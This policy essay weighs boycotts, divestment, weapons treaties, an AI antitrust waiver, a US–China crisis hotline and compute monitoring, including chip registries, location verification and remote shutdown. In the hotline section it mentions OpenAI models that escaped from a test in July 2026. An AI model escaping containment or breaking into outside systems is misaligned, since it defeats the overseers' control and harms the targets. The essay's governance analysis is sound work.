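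The centre stayed open, so its work didn't stop or move elsewhere. At most the work changed, and even that is doubtful, because KAIST said it had never intended to build autonomous weapons and outsiders couldn't check what the centre did next. The boycott still produced a clear public commitment with almost no downside.

This kind of boycott could build norms against weapons work by making it embarrassing for a university that depends on foreign colleagues. It could do harm if the work moved to a secretive military laboratory, or if the people best able to find faults in a weapon refused to look at it. Suppose a successful boycott prevents ten wrongful deaths and a failed one causes two. A boycott would then break even if its chance of failure were 10 ÷ (10 + 2) = 83%. Both death counts are guesses, but the possible harm looks small next to the benefit because researchers can end a boycott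 whenever they like.

The university boycott will work best if universities still do important military research. If companies and government laboratories do nearly all of it, the boycott will have little effect, good or bad.

The KAIST boycott had a specific demand and ended when the university met it. Its main weakness was that nobody checked whether the university kept its promise, so organisers should also ask for a yearly public list of the laboratory's military projects. They should exempt research on testing weapons and preventing accidents. With those changes, the verdict is "good if redesigned". A general refusal to do any military work would fail because it would drive away the careful people too. Evidence that boycotted laboratories transfer their projects elsewhere would count against even this narrower boycott.

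### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to use AI to pick out objects in drone footage. Google supplied some of the technology and said it only flagged images for people to review. Thousands of Google employees signed a protest letter, and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract, and it promised not to develop AI for weapons.

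Maven continued after Google left. Palantir became its main software supplier, and in 2024 won a contract worth up to $480 million for the system that grew out of the project. Nothing suggests that Google's departure made the Pentagon more cautious. There is also no evidence that Palantir was less careful than Google would have been, since nobody can observe what Google would have built.

Google dropped its promise in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who had signed a public pledge against lethal autonomous weapons in 2018, co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. This closely fits the unstable equilibrium, because Google's restraint lasted less than seven years and ended when the company judged that others would not hold back.

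### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The American military began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024, according to a court order quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept, and it refused on the 26th, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

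Anthropic was not boycotting the military, or even all autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that current AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, but that such weapons might later prove vital to national defence. He offered to help with research to make them more reliable.

President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop dealing with Anthropic, and Hegseth declared it a "supply chain risk". The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with the company, began removing Claude and barred other contractors from subcontracting to Anthropic, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic pointed out that this contradicted the Pentagon's requirement that it keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

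Two courts then reached opposite results because the government had used two different laws. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains that each court considered a separate designation.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| March | Federal court in San Francisco | Temporarily blocks the ban on Claude |
| 8 April | Appeals court in Washington | Refuses to suspend the other designation during the case |
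| August | Federal court in San Francisco | Rules the first designation illegal |
| 25 September | Appeals court in Washington | Upholds the second designation by two votes to one |

The San Francisco judge called the government's action "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The majority on the appeals panel in Washington found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. According to MeriTalk, the split between the courts kept Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts but let it work with other agencies. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings for the government in three major cases since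 2018.

Within hours of Trump's order, the work moved to OpenAI, which announced an agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. Its published terms allowed all lawful purposes and barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI argued that this would hold the Pentagon to its existing rules even if those rules later changed. But the existing rules, which call for "appropriate levels of human judgment", don't ban autonomous weapons, so OpenAI's limit was weaker than the one Anthropic had insisted on.

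### Do company refusals build norms or remove careful suppliers?

After Anthropic's refusal, employees of OpenAI and Google, retired officers and former security officials filed briefs on its side, according to Clearinghouse. Many of them may have objected mainly to the government punishing a company for its views, which requires no opinion about autonomous weapons. Their support therefore may not mean that a norm is spreading among competitors' staff.

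AFPI, a policy group that says it filed the only brief on the government's side in the appeals court, argued that a supplier can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". This is a serious objection even for people who like Anthropic's limits, because the next supplier might use such a veto for worse reasons. It also supports having legislators set the limits.

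The Pentagon's response has made it riskier for companies to refuse its demands in the future. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the D.C. Circuit's ruling exposes companies to punishment for such refusals, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) calls the decision troubling and warns of more uncertainty for contractors. Anthropic and CCIA, a trade association, both have an interest in the outcome, but they are probably right that executives will take the ruling into account.

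A company's refusal stops the work only if no other capable supplier will do it. If there are five capable suppliers and each has an 80% chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. One willing company is enough for the work to go ahead, just as one enthusiast is enough to launch a bad campaign under the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose that autonomous weapons would otherwise cause 100 wrongful deaths. A refusal that led the military to keep human approval might prevent 25 of them, while one that moved the work to a supplier with weaker limits might cause 15 more. The break-even chance of harm is then

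25 ÷ (25 + 15) = 62.5%.

The work went to other suppliers in both cases, but only Anthropic's clearly went to one with a weaker limit. Estimates from 40% to 80% seem defensible, and that range includes values on both sides of the threshold.

A lone refusal looks best when a legislature is already considering limits, because the dispute gives legislators a reason to act. It looks worst during a war, when the military wants the technology quickly and will take whatever is available. In April the Washington court cited "an active military conflict" as a reason not to interfere with the Pentagon's choice.

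The obvious redesign is for every major supplier to insist on the same limits, or for Congress to put them into procurement law. One company can do neither. It also can't easily reverse a refusal, since the customer may not come back. Whether the refusal helped depends on whether the dispute makes the Pentagon's rules stricter or looser, and that may take years to find out. A lone company's refusal is therefore classed as "sign unclear". The company may still have good moral reasons to refuse, but advocates who want fewer civilian deaths would do better to campaign for the procurement law.

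### Pressure through money

Investors who sell a company's shares in protest hope to make raising money more expensive for the company. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen calculated the size of this effect in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021). The effect depends on how much money joins the boycott, how much of the stock market the shunned companies make up, and how closely their shares move with the rest of the market.

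Suppose that investors with 20% of all the money sell their shares in arms companies worth 1% of the market. The remaining investors have to hold a quarter more of these shares than before (1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25), and will want a slightly higher return for the extra risk. Assume that shares normally earn 6 percentage points more than safe assets, and that arms shares are as volatile as the market and have a correlation of 0.7 with it. The extra return is then about

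6 × (1 − 0.7²) × 0.01 × 0.25 ≈ 0.008 percentage points.

Divestment would raise a weapons maker's cost of capital too little to make it cancel a weapon. Berk and van Binsbergen concluded that socially conscious investors would need more than 80% of all investable wealth to raise the cost of capital by one percentage point. They recommend that investors keep their shares and use their votes.

If divestment did have a noticeable effect, it could be a harmful one. Samuel Hartzmark and Kelly Shue's *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* (2022) found that heavily polluting firms pollute more when financing becomes more expensive. A firm short of cash tends to stick with what it already does, because cleaner methods require investment that pays off only later. An arms company might similarly cut back on testing or more precise guidance. This is only an analogy, since the study measured greenhouse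 gases and arms companies sell mostly to governments, which can pay more if they want the weapon badly enough.

Cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, are a closer comparison. Many European funds refuse to invest in companies that make them. In 2020 the Hanwha group, which was on their exclusion lists, spun off its cluster munitions business into a separate firm, which kept making the weapons. Textron, the last American manufacturer, did stop in 2016, but the US government had just halted deliveries to Saudi Arabia, a major customer, so pressure from investors wasn't the only reason.

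Consumers have little power over most arms companies, which don't sell to them, but they have more over AI companies. After OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement, uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose by 295% in a day, according to the analytics firm Sensor Tower, and Claude went to the top of Apple's download chart. Within days OpenAI added stronger language on domestic surveillance to the contract. The boycott probably helped, although OpenAI also faced criticism from its own staff. The change did much less to strengthen the limits on weapons. A consumer boycott could also do harm, because it punishes only companies that sell to consumers and so gives an advantage to military specialists.

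For both kinds of pressure, the likely benefit and the likely harm are small. Which is larger may depend on who leads in AI, because a boycott has more force while a few consumer companies lead and less once specialist suppliers catch up. Investors who sell their shares can buy them back, so mistakes are easy to undo. Voting the shares may well work better, but it is an alternative to a boycott.

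The verdict on divestment is "test first". Researchers could compare companies that large funds excluded over cluster munitions with similar arms companies that weren't excluded, and count how many in each group stopped production, sold the business or carried on. Public records should be enough to answer this within a year. If most of the excluded companies sold the business to less visible owners, campaigners should give up on divestment. If many of them stopped production and the companies that weren't excluded did not, divestment would be worth trying against makers of autonomous weapons.

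### What happened to the landmine and cluster munition treaties?

The 1997 landmine treaty bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. More than 160 states joined, though the US, Russia and China never did. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and most of the countries that once produced mines have stopped. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013, then rose to more than 6,000 in 2024. Wars in Syria, Ukraine and Myanmar account for much of the increase, so the figures don't isolate the treaty's effect.

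The best argument for stigma is that it influences states outside the treaty. The US has hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991, although it never gave up the right to do so. But it may have had little need for them, and in 2024 it agreed to send some to Ukraine.

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the landmine treaty, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, which has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty, though the text doesn't provide for suspension and doesn't let a state at war complete a withdrawal. Lithuania had already left the 2008 cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, the first state to do so.

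The withdrawals only partly support the reader's objection. Russia was almost certain not to hold back, and by the payoff table a state in Finland's position should build. The states that withdrew were the ones facing the greatest threat. About 160 others have stayed so far, including Norway, which also borders Russia, even though three major powers never took part.

Autonomous weapons would be harder to stigmatise than landmines. Landmines were cheap and fairly marginal for most armies, and an inspector can count them. Autonomy is far more valuable, because a drone that picks its own targets keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link. It is also mostly software, so an army could turn a remote-controlled drone into an autonomous one overnight, and an inspector looking at the aircraft would see no difference.

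### The UN talks in late 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 members and decides by consensus. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, wanted negotiations on an agreement to start by the end of 2026. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. The resolution warned of an arms race and a lower threshold for conflict, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

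The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Instead, an expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 working out an "instrument", and states will decide later whether to make it binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The US preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law was enough. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

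*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened during the final night. At about two in the morning, delegates were still considering a plan to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone, because Russia would not accept either. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News also reports that countries settled for a softened agreement. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the result a "significant step forward".

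The US has moved away from global rules on military AI in general. It supported a UN resolution on the subject in 2024 but voted against a similar one a year later, alongside Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The US feared the later resolution would be a first step towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

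Supporters could now negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as Løvold recommends. Both earlier treaties came about this way, after talks under the same convention had failed to produce a ban. But a treaty that the US and Russia don't join would mainly bind the countries least likely to use the weapons recklessly.

### Should states renounce the weapons?

A treaty could help by making the weapons more expensive to build, even for outsiders, and by making members more confident that the others will comply. It could do harm by leaving a threatened member unable to defend itself, or by driving work into secret programmes with less testing. In the payoff table, a member needs to be at least 50% to 67% confident in its rivals, which Brazil could easily be but Estonia could not.

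| Future | Effect of a total ban | Effect of a narrower ban |
|---|---|---|
| Major powers join and accept inspection | Positive | Positive |
| Major powers stay out, but few members face attack | Slightly positive | Slightly positive |
| Major powers stay out and threaten members | Negative for those members, some of which leave | Around zero |

The narrower ban would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and require human control over the rest, roughly as the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed. Members could still use autonomous systems to shoot down missiles or destroy tanks, which is most of what a threatened country needs. The AI researcher Stuart Russell has suggested banning lethal autonomous weapons that weigh less than 400 grams, to prevent swarms of tiny drones that hunt people. A weight limit is easy to check, but the list's author suspected this one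 came from an 1868 agreement on exploding bullets and noted that a 300-gram weapon might be possible. A rule about targets addresses the danger better, though inspectors would need access to software and records of past strikes to enforce it.

States can leave a treaty, as the Baltic countries did, so a mistake wouldn't be permanent. Waiting is riskier, because armies that have built their tactics around autonomous weapons will be much less willing to give them up. The expert group's work in 2027 and 2028 should show whether the US and Russia will accept any binding limit.

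A treaty is therefore "good if redesigned", and advocates should campaign for the narrow version. If a country gives up every autonomous weapon on its own while a hostile neighbour builds them, it is unclear at best whether the net effect is good. Good evidence that the landmine ban never influenced countries outside it would be the strongest reason to change the verdict on the treaty, because a treaty without the major powers depends almost entirely on influencing countries that haven't joined.

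## Do the proposals called robustly good pass the same test?

Of the three proposals that "seemed robustly good" to the reader of the 2025 list, only the crisis hotline passes as it stands, and it may not achieve much. Compute monitoring passes if it means a register of large data centres, but not if it means chips that officials can switch off remotely. The antitrust waiver could do more good than the hotline but also more harm, and it needs redesigning.

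A policy may have no known drawbacks only because nobody has examined it. We can judge all three proposals by whether they lower the probability of an AI catastrophe, including a war over AI, in the next ten years.

### What competition law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, meaning that they won't hear any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a joint pause in AI development as illegal per se, because the companies would be agreeing not to make products.

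Courts may reject safety as a defense even under the rule of reason. An American engineers' association once banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a safety argument about AI, where the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders, but no company can count on that.

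The features that would make a pause work also make it easier to prosecute. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should stop work on it and notify other developers, who would then stop work on similar models. There is little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to stop, but then no company can rely on the others to do so. A contract with inspections and penalties would let them rely on each other, but it would also be proof of an agreement. Felstead considers it safer for each company to sign separately with the same auditor, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's product.

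Even a lawsuit that would probably fail can deter a company. Customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses, and a court can make any one of the companies involved pay the whole sum. If a pause cost subscribers $2 billion, the damages would be $6 billion, and a 10% chance of losing would mean an expected cost of $600 million. Most of the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe would go to other people, so a company considering only its own interests might well refuse to pause.

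### Has the law stopped anyone?

The evidence that competition law has prevented useful cooperation is weak. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a 2025 joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic that covered only models they had already released, but companies also have commercial reasons to hide unreleased models from rivals. Anthropic has said that clearer rules would help it decide how far to cooperate on safety standards. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* says that American companies aren't working together to stop Chinese laboratories from copying their models through distillation. The list's author thought that most companies didn't really fear prosecution and that executives used the law as an excuse to turn down safety agreements.

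Events in September 2026 support the list's author. *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that on 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that there was no need to wait for one. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI then confirmed that it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

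Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down. Stan notes that the complaint uses Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. The subscribers say they don't object to companies asking for a waiver, but their complaint shows that asking publicly can be risky. Even if the companies win, their lawyers will probably be more cautious next time, so the case for a waiver is stronger than it was when the reader endorsed it.

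A company doesn't need a waiver to slow down by itself. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei disclosed in late November that Anthropic had delayed training. A waiver would matter only for delays that a company won't accept unless its rivals do too.

### What a waiver would permit

One proposal on the list is a letter from the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division promising not to prosecute companies for discussing minimum safety standards. Such a letter would do little harm, but it couldn't have prevented the September lawsuit because it wouldn't bind state governments or private plaintiffs. Only a statute can protect companies from suits by those parties.

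In July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. The bill would let companies share information about serious AI security risks, including theft, weapons development, loss of human control and AI that improves itself. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the training or release of AI if they first told the Justice Department in writing which risk they were addressing and what they planned to restrict.

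The bill has several safeguards. In court, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and almost entirely to reduce the risk. The attorney general could also ask a judge to stop an agreement that was likely to increase AI security risks overall, which amounts to a legal test of whether the agreement does net harm.

The bill also has gaps. The companies need only give notice, not get approval, and the notices stay secret. The exemption for sharing information explicitly rules out price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts, but the exemption for agreements to delay has no such wording. A court would probably reject a price-fixing scheme anyway, because its purpose wouldn't be safety, but a rival harmed by a secret agreement might never find out about it. The House Rules Committee (2026) received an amendment in June with similar wording on price-fixing and the burden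 of proof.

Congress has come close to passing an antitrust exemption for AI. Senators had secured a narrow one in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Google has publicly supported the Schiff and Banks bill.

Senior officials are hostile to an antitrust exemption for AI companies. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was giving a personal opinion, and feared that the companies wanted to keep out competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration has called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley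 and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Many antitrust specialists would prefer official guidance. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance, which is easier than a statute to amend or withdraw. The FTC and the Justice Department asked for comments on new guidance in February 2026, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, urged them to include protection for work on AI safety. But like a letter, guidance can't stop a customer from suing.

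### When cooperation on safety became collusion

One of the Chamber's experts warned of "a long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Three cases show how this can happen.

In the 1950s American carmakers agreed to work together on pollution-control equipment and share their patents. In 1969 the Justice Department accused them of using the agreement to delay the equipment, since no company had to fear that another would install it first. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt.

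Similarly, the European Commission found in 2021 that the German carmakers Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. It fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total but did not fine Daimler, which had revealed the cartel.

In the third case, American makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring tried to exclude a rival product, plastic pipe. In 1980 they recruited about 230 people to attend the annual meeting of the National Fire Protection Association and vote against approving it. They argued that plastic was a fire hazard and won by four votes. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused to give them immunity from antitrust law.

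These cases came to light because somebody sued or confessed, so they don't show how often cooperation on safety goes wrong. Both groups of carmakers limited how much they would do for public health, and AI developers could similarly agree that nobody will test a model for more than a month. A waiver should therefore protect promises to do at least a certain amount of safety work, but never promises to limit it.

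The small number of frontier developers makes collusion easier. In March 2026, a White House official welcomed competition between "at least five frontier AI labs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). If all the labs agreed on a low standard, customers who wanted a safer model would have no other frontier lab to buy from.

### The verdict on a waiver

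Suppose a genuine safety agreement would lower the probability of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, while an agreement to limit safety work would raise it by half a point. A waiver would then do net good unless more than 67% (1 ÷ 1.5) of the agreements limited safety work. The historical cases don't suggest a proportion that high.

A private agreement could do more harm if legislators took it as a reason not to pass a law, as they can with voluntary standards. If the law would have lowered the probability by 3 percentage points, an agreement that lowers it by 1 point does net harm if it has more than a one-in-three chance of displacing the law. That chance is probably low while President Trump opposes regulation, but it could rise quickly under a government that wanted to regulate.

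A temporary pause could also help reckless competitors. If only the careful companies join, a careless one gets further ahead of them, and a pause among American companies gives Chinese developers time to catch up. Felstead quotes Anthropic's warning that this "could leave everyone less safe".

The waiver is therefore "good if redesigned". The Senate bill needs to explicitly ban price-fixing and boycotts in agreements to delay, and to expire after two or three years. A government official should attend the companies' meetings, and the Justice Department should publish each notice once secrecy is no longer necessary. The Defense Production Act, an emergency law from 1950, is a precedent. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if the government sponsors their agreement and supervises the meetings.

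A law requiring developers to stop at a stated danger threshold would be even better, because obeying it wouldn't be a conspiracy. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution but the least likely to happen soon. A waiver would add less if the companies win the September lawsuit on the grounds that safety talks are legal, but it would be much more valuable if courts treat even those talks as illegal.

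### How countries have used hotlines

A crisis hotline between the US and China would let either government explain an AI accident before the other mistook it for an attack. If the OpenAI models that escaped from a test in July 2026 had broken into a Chinese bank instead of an American company, officials in Beijing might have suspected an American operation.

The model for such a line is the one between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between the two leaders took hours to arrive, and the following year they agreed to set up a direct link. It used teleprinters rather than telephones, and the written messages reduced the risk of mistranslation and gave leaders time to think.

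The two leaders first used the hotline in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when they exchanged about 20 messages. After Israel attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, by mistake, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that American aircraft were on their way only to investigate. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to threaten military action if Israel did not stop fighting, and Johnson moved warships closer to Syria. In 1979 President Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and got a reply that he considered a lie.

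The line was evidently useful for explaining innocent movements, but it didn't make either side honest or friendly. Nobody can say whether it prevented a war, because we can't know how the same crises would have gone without it.

### When China doesn't pick up

The US already has a military hotline with China, contrary to what the list's author thought. The two defence ministries have had one since 2008, and the two presidents have had one for longer. But China often doesn't answer. When an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, American officials spent hours trying to reach anyone senior. China suspended several military channels in 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 the Chinese defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the US shot down a Chinese balloon.

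Part of the reason may be that Chinese officials decide little without instructions from above, so the person at the other end has nothing to say. Some Chinese officials have also compared a hotline to a seat belt for a speeding driver, arguing that it makes the US feel safe enough to patrol close to China. Real seat belts turned out to have only a small effect on how much risk drivers take.

The United States and China have had limited formal contact on AI. Their officials held the first government talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024 and announced no agreement. Six months later, the two presidents issued a statement on human control of nuclear weapons. In November 2026, Trump was preparing for talks with Xi Jinping, which would be a natural occasion to agree on a hotline for AI emergencies. The two countries still seem to lack one.

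### Harmful, or only useless?

The hotline could do harm if somebody used AI to forge a message or a leader's voice, which worried the list's author, or if one side took an unanswered call as a sign of hostility. Politicians might also treat the line as a substitute for an agreement on AI, although few would be satisfied with such a modest measure for long.

For most of these paths to matter, there has to be a crisis first. Suppose a working line would stop one AI crisis in ten from turning into a catastrophe, while a forged or misunderstood message would turn one crisis in a hundred into a catastrophe that wouldn't otherwise have happened. If *a* is the share of crises in which the other side answers, the line does net good when

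0.1 × *a* > 0.01,

that is, when the other side answers at least once in every ten crises. China's record is poor, but probably not that poor. The figures are guesses, but the chance of a crisis doesn't affect the result, because it multiplies both sides equally.

Simple precautions would reduce the danger further. The line should carry written messages, with codes that prove who sent them, and both sides should test it every day. They should also agree in advance that silence has no meaning. The US and Russia adapted their crisis links to a new technology in 2013 by agreeing to report serious cyber incidents over an existing channel for nuclear messages. President Obama used it in October 2016 to warn Russia about interfering in the American election.

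The hotline is "robustly good". Its most likely failure is that nobody answers, which would leave both countries about where they are now. Its benefit is likely to be small. The main reason to change the verdict would be evidence that leaders take greater risks once they have a hotline.

### Four kinds of compute monitoring

"Compute monitoring" covers measures that give governments very different amounts of power.

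| Measure | What officials learn or control | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns large numbers of AI chips, and where | Leaks, and help for a government that wants to seize them |
| Location verification | Whether a chip is roughly where its owner says | Buyers choose other chips |
| Checks on use | Whether a data centre is training new models or only running existing ones | Theft of trade secrets |
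| Remote shutdown | Whether the chip works at all | A hacker or a government disables thousands of chips at once |

Marsh is confident about very few AI policies. One is a registry that would list the owner and location of each powerful AI chip. He expects the US to be able to find most of these chips worldwide without other countries' help. Within the US, the government could use the Defense Production Act to make owners report their chips. The US could later compare its list with a Chinese one.

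Marsh's main argument is that a deal to slow AI development could collapse if either side suspected the other of hiding chips. Starting a chip registry now would make a deal easier because the number of chips is growing fast and China is learning to make its own. Even if there is never a deal, the US will have spent little, and it could delete the registry or stop updating it.

Marsh also wants the US to develop equipment that would limit a data centre to running approved models. A government could then enforce a pause in training without unplugging the chips. AI companies would fight unplugging them because they earn most of their money by running models for customers. Countries would need a few thousand trained installers and inspectors, so Marsh suggests trying the equipment in small data centres first. Nobody has a working version yet, so this part of the plan belongs in the "test first"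 class.

### How a chip can prove where it is

The most practical form of location verification uses the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server sends a chip a question, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key that no other chip has. Light in a fibre-optic cable covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the answer within 10 milliseconds of sending the question, the signal travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. A smuggler can only delay the answer, which makes the chip seem farther from the server.

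Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require location verification on export-controlled chips within six months of becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has approved a version. In July 2026 the Senate's leaders on defence planned to add the act to their version of the annual defence bill, but the two chambers still had to agree on a final text.

Six months is too short to redesign a chip, which takes years, but software may be enough to meet the deadline. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had built optional software that lets customers check where their chips are.

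### China's reaction to alleged tracking

Proposals to track chips have already made some buyers suspicious. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and argued publicly against adding any. Two weeks later Reuters reported that American officials had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI servers. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

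China also wanted to promote its own chipmakers, so the tracking proposals may have been a pretext. But if monitoring drives buyers to untraceable chips, governments could know less than before. Suppose inspectors can account for 80% of the world's AI chips without location verification, and for 98% of the chips that have it. If a share *s* of buyers switch to untraceable chips, inspectors can account for 98% × (1 − *s*) of all chips, which falls below 80% when *s* is above about 18%.

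This danger is smaller than it was in 2025. Nvidia has stopped selling AI chips to China, so there are few legal buyers left there to drive away, and buyers elsewhere can't easily get Huawei's chips in large numbers. The danger will grow if China starts exporting chips in bulk. Even then, the true threshold is probably above 18%, because inspectors can find a large data centre whatever chips it contains.

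### Security holes, surveillance and state power

A feature that gives officials access to a machine can also let other people in. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while keeping a spare key for the government. The following year the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could keep the encryption and block the government's access. In 2004 and 2005 unknown intruders used wiretapping functions built into Vodafone's Greek network to listen to the prime minister and about 100 other people.

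This problem is most serious for remote shutdown, because an enemy who stole the codes could switch off hospitals' and banks' AI systems all at once. Location verification is much safer if the chip can only respond to queries and can't execute commands. The design should be public so that outside experts can look for flaws.

Tyler Cowen's fear of mass surveillance applies mainly to checks on ordinary users. A registry that covers only sites with more than, say, 10,000 advanced chips would include a few hundred companies and public bodies, and no home computers. Officials would learn where the chips are but not what anyone does with them. Congress would have to set the threshold in law, because officials could otherwise keep lowering it.

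Concentrated state power is harder to rule out. A government that wanted to take over private AI development could use the registry to find the chips, and a foreign enemy could steal it to choose targets. But both could find most large data centres anyway from electricity records or satellite images, so the registry adds only a little danger. Remote shutdown would add far more, because a president could threaten to switch off the chips of any company that refused an order.

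A registry of large sites is therefore "robustly good", provided the law fixes the threshold and protects the data. Location verification is "good if redesigned" so that its design is public and it can't be used to control the chip. It's unclear whether remote shutdown would do net good or net harm. It might stop a runaway AI system when nothing else could, but nobody can test that in advance, and a mistake could be disastrous. If the Chip Security Act took effect and many buyers then turned to untraceable chips, advocates should drop location verification and keep the registry.

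### Does low harm mean low benefit?

Marsh describes four ways AI development could go, which can serve as test futures. He thinks the first is the least likely and the last two are the most likely. The signs below are judgements, not measurements.

| Future | Redesigned waiver | Hotline | Registry of large sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US and China agree to slow down | Slightly positive, since governments would set the limits | Positive | Strongly positive, since the deal needs it |
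| The US government builds a lead and spends it on safety | Positive if companies share safety research | Positive, since the risk of war is high | Positive, though it makes a takeover of private chips slightly easier |
| Companies race, and the leader is fairly careful | Strongly positive | Slightly positive | Slightly positive |
| Companies race, and the leader is careless | Negative if only the careful companies pause | Around zero | Around zero unless the government acts |

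The waiver does best in one of the more likely futures, but it's the only one of the three policies that clearly does harm in any of them. The attorney general's power to stop an agreement that increases risk was written for this case, but it would work only if officials used it in time.

The hotline and the registry are safe, but achieve little by themselves, because neither makes anyone do anything differently. The registry is still a better use of an advocate's time. A deal between the US and China could do far more to prevent a catastrophe than either measure, and while negotiators could set up a hotline in a few months, they couldn't quickly trace millions of chips that nobody had tracked.
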